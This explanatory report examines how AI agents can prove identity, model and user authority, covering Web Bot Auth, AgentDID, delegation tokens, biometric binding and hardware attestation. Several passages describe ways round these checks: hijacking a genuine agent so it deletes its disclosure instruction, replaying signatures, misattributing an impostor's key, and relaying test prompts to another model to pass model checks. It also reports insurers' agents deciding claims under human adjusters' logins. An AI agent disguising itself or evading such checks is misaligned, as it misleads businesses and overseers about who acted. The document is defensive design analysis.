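The basic email system let senders write any address they liked in the "From" line, and early web users had no good way to confirm who ran a site. Now a domain's owner can publish a key that lets the receiving mail server verify signed messages, and certificates let a browser confirm which domain it has reached. If engineers can build similar checks for agents, then agents are open to spoofing only because the weakness hasn't been fixed yet.

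Checks of user IDs and IP addresses already expose some impostors, which gives this objection some support, though neither kind of check works everywhere.

The history of email is only partly encouraging. Domain checks made it harder to forge an exact address, but fraudsters turned to lookalike domains and stolen accounts, and email fraud is still common.

Agents also make claims that email authentication was never meant to cover. A mail server can confirm which domain sent a message, but not whether Anna approved the purchase or which model wrote the text. Similarly, *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that newer protocols for agents can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action. The objection therefore shows that "structurally" is wrong where an impostor merely copies a name, but it is weaker where the agent is genuine and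 the doubt is about who is directing it.

### Compliance, purpose and enforcement

"Undeliverable" could mean that a provider fails to give the notice, that the notice informs nobody, or that the authorities cannot act against those who break the rule.

Spoofing rarely prevents compliance, but it can when an attacker takes control of a genuine agent. Ash worked from text files that it could edit. If one of them had contained the instruction to identify itself as an AI, the outsider could have had Ash delete that instruction. In discussing permissions, Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction, and that software outside the model should withhold the ability to delete. The same reasoning applies to notices. A mail program that adds "AI agent" to the top of every outgoing message will keep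 adding it after an attacker has taken control of the agent.

The argument does establish the failure of purpose, at least where impostors are common and checks are weak. Better wording won't help, since an impostor can copy it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people should be free to send agents to websites on their behalf, but accepts that a website can't be expected to honour that choice if it can't verify the agent and its principal. If the hotel can't tell Anna's agent from its imitators, it may turn them all away, and Anna then can't use her agent there even though it followed every rule.

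Spoofing makes enforcement harder because impostors can forge messages and providers can deny sending real ones. According to the European Commission (2026), its enforcement powers and those of the national authorities began to apply on 2 August 2026. Suppose a clerk complains that an agent signed its email "Anna" and gave no notice. The provider replies that its agent always gives notice, so somebody else must have sent the email. The authority can demand the provider's documentation, but it needs evidence that links the email to the provider's system. If the provider is telling the truth, the authority has to look for an impostor who may have left only a copied name and a rented address.

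Many breaches will also go unreported, because a clerk who thinks the sender is human has no reason to complain. The easiest cases to bring will be against providers that label their agents under their own names but make a mistake in the label. An operator that hides its agents is less likely to be fined, which weakens everyone else's incentive to comply.

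## Can an agent prove who it is and whom it acts for?

An agent can prove that it holds a particular key. With more elaborate methods, it can also offer evidence that Anna approved a request or that a particular model is running. No single method covers all four claims in the email to the hotel. Most also work only with software built to check them, so they don't help a clerk reading an inbox.

### Signed web requests

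Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets bots and agents sign the requests they send to websites. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google. If the provider of Anna's agent adopted the protocol, a visit to the Harbour Hotel's website would go like this:

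1. The provider creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed path on its own domain.
2. The agent prepares a request and signs parts of it with the private key. It must sign at least the hotel's domain name and the address of the provider's directory.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers and when it expires, and the directory's address.
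4. The hotel's server downloads the directory over an encrypted connection, finds the key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later visits.
5. The hotel decides how to treat the visitor.

The agent's identity under this protocol is the directory's web address. The agent can write any address in the header, so the address is only a claim until the hotel has found the right key there. The hotel can then set limits for the address as it would for a user-agent string, except that a stranger can't use the address to impersonate the agent. The provider can replace its keys without losing its identity, because the address stays the same.

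This supports the claim that the hotel is dealing with the same agent as before, or at least with the same provider's service. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* gives the address of that agent's key directory and notes that end users can control the agent. A valid signature therefore links a request to OpenAI's service but doesn't identify the user who asked for it. It also doesn't show that an AI made the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity too.

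The minimum signature is also easy to reuse because it covers the hotel's domain but not the page, the type of request or the content. Anyone who obtains one, for instance from a carelessly kept server log, can attach it to a different request to the same hotel until it expires. A signature the agent made to look at rooms could accompany a cancellation. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and an agent can sign more of the request to limit how a thief could use the signature. A site can also demand a nonce, but the draft makes none of this compulsory. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal website, Cloudflare's own checker ignores nonces, and Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute.

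The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The provider can delete the key from its directory, but sites that have stored a copy will accept it until they next refresh, which can take a day in the draft's sample directory.

The protection fails if a server searches its stored keys by key number alone. Suppose an impostor publishes a key at its own address and visits the hotel once, so that the hotel stores the key. The impostor then sends a request that names OpenAI's directory but is signed with the impostor's key. The hotel's server finds a match and attributes the request to OpenAI. OpenAI can't detect this, because the server never contacts its directory. The draft therefore requires servers to look up the address and the key together.

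### Credentials that an agent carries

A web address suits a company with many agents, but some agents move between platforms or belong to individuals. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a decentralised identifier recorded on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company runs. The agent also carries verifiable credentials, which are statements about it signed by an issuer.

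The agent's controller registers the identifier with two key pairs, one for changing the identity record and one for the agent's everyday signing. Someone who steals the everyday key can't change that record. An issuer then checks who controls the agent, whether its tools work, how it scores on standard tests and which model it runs. To check the model, the issuer sends a new prompt and looks in the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model adds to its text and that anyone can detect with public information.

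When Anna's agent contacts the hotel's agent, the hotel's agent replies with a nonce. Anna's agent signs the nonce together with its credentials and returns them. The hotel's agent looks up the public key on the blockchain and checks the signature. It also checks that it trusts the issuers, that the credentials belong to this agent and that they haven't expired.

Two further tests concern the agent's current state. In one, the agent must summarise a text, look up the date and calculate a hash within a time limit. In the other, both sides compare hashes of their conversation so far to check that neither has lost part of it.

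Xu and colleagues measured the delays and fees on an Ethereum test network. Registration took 15.37 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average Ethereum prices for the year to November 2025. The identity check took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain, and the whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds. That total barely changed when 50 pairs of agents ran it at once. The delay is acceptable for booking a hotel but too long for loading a web page.

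The fee would also make fake crowds slightly more expensive. An operator would pay about $176 for 200 identities to hold 200 of the hotel's rooms. But an honest provider that wanted a separate identifier for each of a million customers would pay about $880,000.

The weakest part is the check on the model. The issuer runs it once, so the operator can switch to a cheaper model the next day and keep the credential. A dishonest operator could also pass the issuer's prompt to the real Model X and return its answer, and the same method works on the summary test. The paper's security proof defines readiness by what an outsider can observe, so an agent that secretly hands the task to another program still counts as ready. Xu and colleagues assume that issuers are honest, and their experiments measure speed and cost, not how often the tests detect deception.

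Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, try to detect later swaps. Their design combines a hash of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour, its keys and a link to a responsible person. A change in behaviour that doesn't fit the declared model would raise an alarm. Like other behavioural tests of models, this check needs far more replies than a hotel normally receives. The design also leaves out secure hardware so that it can work on more machines, but a hash only identifies a file of weights and can't show that the machine is running it.

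### Proof of Anna's permission

A delegation token that names both Anna and her agent can help show that the agent acts for her. It can also set limits, such as one extra night for no more than €120, and the hotel can check the request against them.

The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards, recommends in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that each agent have its own credentials, linked to both the software and the principal it acts for. It also recommends that tokens for most tasks expire within minutes. Members of the group that wrote the response had seen tokens that lasted four months. They also reported that insurers' agents were deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the records showed a person making each decision.

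Permission becomes harder to check when one agent passes a task to another. Otsuka and colleagues write that each agent in the chain should pass on no more authority than it received. They find that OAuth, the usual framework for access tokens, handles a single step well but has no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) proposes a partial solution, a header that can carry a delegation token with a signed web request.

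A token shows that somebody with access to Anna's account gave permission, but that person may not have been Anna. Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, address this by tying each token to the user's face. Their system, BIND, encrypts the agent's identity and its permitted task, then adds redundant bits so that software can later correct errors. Call the result *A*. A new scan of Anna's face gives a second string of bits, *b′*, and the token contains:

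*S* = *b′* ⊕ *A*

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. When the agent presents the token, an identity service that holds an earlier scan of Anna, *b*, calculates:

*b* ⊕ *S* = *A* ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *b′*)

Two scans of the same face differ in relatively few bits, so the result is *A* with some errors, which the service can correct. Scans of different people differ in too many bits for the correction to work. If the correction succeeds, the service records who gave the permission. A second service then decrypts the agent's identity and task and issues the credentials for the job.

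In the best configuration, BIND accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones in a set of face photographs, and it had room for 1,024 bits of information about the agent and its task. About one genuine approval in 25 would therefore fail, and Anna would have to try again. She would also have to approve any new sub-agent her agent brings in partway through a job. Benjamin and colleagues suggest asking for this approval only for critical tasks.

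The face data is a more serious weakness. Everything else in a token is public or chosen by whoever makes it, so someone with a good enough copy of Anna's face data could create a token for their own agent. The scheme therefore depends on the camera distinguishing Anna from a photograph of her. If her face data is stolen, she can't replace it as she could a password. In the basic design, the identity service stores this data unencrypted, although Benjamin and colleagues suggest ways to protect it.

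In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission suggests another source of proof, the EU's digital identity wallets, which are apps that let people store official credentials and present them online. Otsuka and colleagues note that lawmakers designed the wallets for citizens, not for agents. Anna might use hers to sign a permission that her agent then presents alongside its own key. This would give the hotel strong evidence that a real, identifiable person had approved the request. But the footnote doesn't define how an agent would do this, and giving the agent free use of the wallet would repeat the mistake of sharing a password with it. The hotel also only needs to know that the guest who made the reservation wants to change it, not who she legally is.

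### Tying a credential to one machine and one model

Attestation provides signed evidence of what software is running on a machine. SPIFFE, a set of standards for identifying software in data centres, gives each running process its own short-lived certificate after checking certain facts about it, which makes it possible to distinguish thousands of copies of the same agent. Otsuka and colleagues rate it the most mature form of authentication they examined, but Ramil and colleagues point out that it identifies the machine or container, not the model's weights.

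Secure hardware keeps a program and its data in a protected area that the machine's operator can't alter, and it signs a report containing hashes of what it has loaded. If the agent's software creates its private key inside that area, and the report includes the matching public key, a thief who copies the agent's files won't get the private key. If the report also includes a hash of the weights, the hotel can compare that hash with one that the developer of Model X has published.

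Cai and colleagues measured how much this slowed down a small Llama model with eight billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Measure | Requests at once | Ordinary mode | Protected mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

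The 3% figure matters most to providers, who serve many customers at once and usually charge by the token. The largest models run on many chips, so the figure could be different for them.

This method requires trusting the chip maker instead of the operator. The provider also has to offer attestation, and the hotel needs reliable hashes for both the model and the software around it. Zero-knowledge proofs are a purely mathematical alternative. They could show that a model produced a reply without revealing its weights or relying on special hardware, but Cai and colleagues describe the computational overhead for large models as substantial.

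Even then, the hotel has to connect the report to the message. If only the model runs in the protected area, the agent's other software can rewrite the model's reply before sending it. To prevent this, that software would have to run inside it too and sign each message. Hidden instructions on a web page can also hijack an attested agent, just as they can hijack one with an ordinary key.

The methods support different claims:

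| Method | It is an AI | It is the named agent | It acts for Anna | It runs on Model X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | No | Yes, but only down to the directory's address | No | No |
| AgentDID | Weak evidence from the summary test | Yes | Identifies the controller, not what Anna permitted | Only when the issuer tested it |
| Ordinary delegation token | No | Yes, if only that agent can use the token | Yes, if the issuer is trustworthy | No |
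| BIND | No | Yes | Yes, if the scan is of a live person | No |
| EU wallet | No | No | Only with a signed permission | No |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if it covers the whole message | Yes, down to one running copy | No | Yes, if the developer publishes a hash |

An agent can also simply decline to present any of this evidence, so none of these methods exposes one that signs as "Anna".

### Where adoption stands in late 2026

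Web Bot Auth is already in use but isn't yet a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for it. The group aimed to submit the main specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*. The history page for the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group approved the first version under its own name on 1 September. That draft will expire on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it.

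The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (June 2026) would standardise the information that signing agents publish about themselves. Sheffer (2026) announced a new version of a draft on signed requests between programs inside and across companies' data centres.

In the US, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Otsuka and colleagues list it among the main US policy documents on AI identity, along with NIST's concept paper on the subject, which they say lacks guidance on implementation. They conclude that no single standard covers the whole life of an agent's identity. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and FIDO, an alliance that develops alternatives to passwords, among the industry groups working on trust and human approval for agents.

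At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues that signed its requests. *The age of agents*, by Cloudflare, lists ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first agents Cloudflare would classify as signed. CHEQ, which sells protection against fake traffic, reports that Shopify began signing in May 2026 and Google in June. A guide on a personal website, *verify an ai agent*, adds Claude and Perplexity, but this is weaker evidence than a statement from the companies.

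Google's description is more cautious than CHEQ's. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the company is testing the protocol with some of its AI agents and signs only some requests from one of them, Google-Agent. It advises websites to keep checking IP addresses and reverse DNS in addition to signatures.

Most website owners would leave the checking to a service that filters their traffic. Google says major services of this kind support the protocol, and Cloudflare's service checks signatures for its customers. According to CHEQ, Shopify also checks signatures, and agents that pass get higher rate limits and access to certain actions. Even when a filtering service supports the protocol, some sites behind it may not use the results. Arkose found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September carried no verified disclosure, which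 suggests that signing was still rare.

### Dishonest agents can sign too

A criminal can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, just as a provider can sign an Agent Card that contains lies. Meunier and Major accept this and say their protocol is for honest clients who want sites to recognise them.

One argument for signatures is that they make a reputation possible. If Anna's agent repeatedly holds rooms and abandons them, the hotel can limit or block its provider's address, which a provider with many customers would want to avoid. But a criminal can replace a blocked address with a new one. The hotel can sensibly respond by letting unfamiliar addresses look at prices but not hold rooms, though this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

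### Agents that sign nothing

*FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise AI browsing agents, calls voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves. The criticism applies to agents meant to pass as people.

Signatures work better against impostors that use a known agent's name, but only if the real agent signs every request. If a provider promises this, a site can reject any unsigned request under that name. Google doesn't yet sign every request from Google-Agent, so an unsigned visitor using that name may be genuine, and the site has to check its IP address instead.

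Websites can encourage agents to sign their requests by offering better service to those that do, as Shopify does, or by refusing a request and asking for a signature. They shouldn't draw conclusions from a missing signature. Meunier and Major point out that most web requests carry none, so its absence doesn't show that a visitor is automated, human or evasive.

### The clerk has nothing to check with

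These methods do little to help the hotel clerk. Web Bot Auth covers web requests, not emails or phone calls, and a clerk can't verify a signature by reading it. A sender can also type "verified agent" in a message without having been verified.

A mail program could verify an agent's credential for the clerk and display the result outside the message, where the sender can't alter it. Until such tools are common, the hotel can ask the agent to make its request through the booking site. The hotel shouldn't follow a verification link in the email, because a fraudster can build a convincing page that shows any agent as genuine.

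If the request comes by phone, the clerk can hang up and call Anna on the number in her reservation. This will settle whether she wants the extra night, but not what kind of system called. Calling back takes the clerk a few minutes and removes some of the convenience that led Anna to use an agent.

### Small developers and private users

If websites admit only agents on an approved list, whoever keeps the list can shut out competitors. Cloudflare has an interest here because it helps write the protocol, checks signatures and decides which agents to classify as signed. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Galilee, Papper and Galloni warn of a future in which a few companies own discovery, identity and payments. They propose using open standards and letting each website choose its own suppliers.

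A small developer needs only a domain, a key and some code to use Web Bot Auth. This is much cheaper than buying a dedicated block of IP addresses, which many small developers can't afford. But nobody has to trust a newcomer just because the protocol is open. The OpenID Foundation expects smaller organisations to rely on trusted bodies run by others instead of judging every issuer themselves. Those bodies would need fair admission rules and an appeals process.

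Proof of identity can also expose what people do. If Anna's agent used one personal key everywhere, hotels, shops and clinics could combine their records of her visits. Meunier and Major therefore advise that a key should represent a company or a role, not a particular person. This protects Anna's privacy, but a signature made with such a key can't show whom the agent acts for.

Other designs also create records. BIND's identity service logs Anna's approvals, and an AgentDID identifier is stored on a public blockchain. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checks can reveal an agent's behaviour, but leave privacy to future work.

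One option is for an agent to prove less about who it is. Hardt and Meunier include pseudonymous keys, which let a site recognise a returning agent without learning a name. Galilee and colleagues describe Private Access Control Tokens, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A shop that knows Anna from her past purchases could issue her agent a token, and the agent could show it to a hotel without revealing who she is. The token could reassure the hotel that the visitor isn't part of a bot attack. But the hotel needs Anna's own permission before it charges her card, and an anonymous token can't show that she gave it.

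### What to do when no proof arrives

In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises organisations that can't wait for all agents to identify themselves. Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, wrote the briefing in August for leaders of public services and established businesses.

When an agent presents evidence, the organisation should check who runs it and whether the person's permission covers this exact action, then keep a record. For any action with serious consequences, the organisation should also apply its own safeguards, whether or not the agent has presented evidence, including a spending cap, a new request for the person's confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. Loosemore advises treating a valid login as "evidence of account control, not proof that a human performed the action".

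A diagram in the briefing gives a stricter rule for agents: "No signature, no entry." The Harbour Hotel could apply this to a separate entrance for agents, but not to its ordinary website, where human guests don't sign anything and a disguised agent looks like one of them. The limits therefore have to apply to everyone. The method then works without detecting agents, but human customers have to put up with extra confirmations.

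Loosemore acknowledges that there is little evidence so far. Early payment schemes suggest that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together, but it is unclear whether the same approach will suit benefits, health care or housing. The approach also won't solve every problem that AI brings to public services. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. Checking identities would not have reduced the workload, because the objections came from real people who were entitled to object.

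When "Anna's booking agent" asks for an extra night, a hotel that follows Loosemore's advice would check any signature or token that comes with the request, then ask Anna to confirm the dates and the price. It would send her a receipt and give her a day to cancel without charge. The hotel has to ask for her confirmation through a channel that the agent doesn't control, because if it writes to a mailbox that the agent can read, the agent may answer for her.
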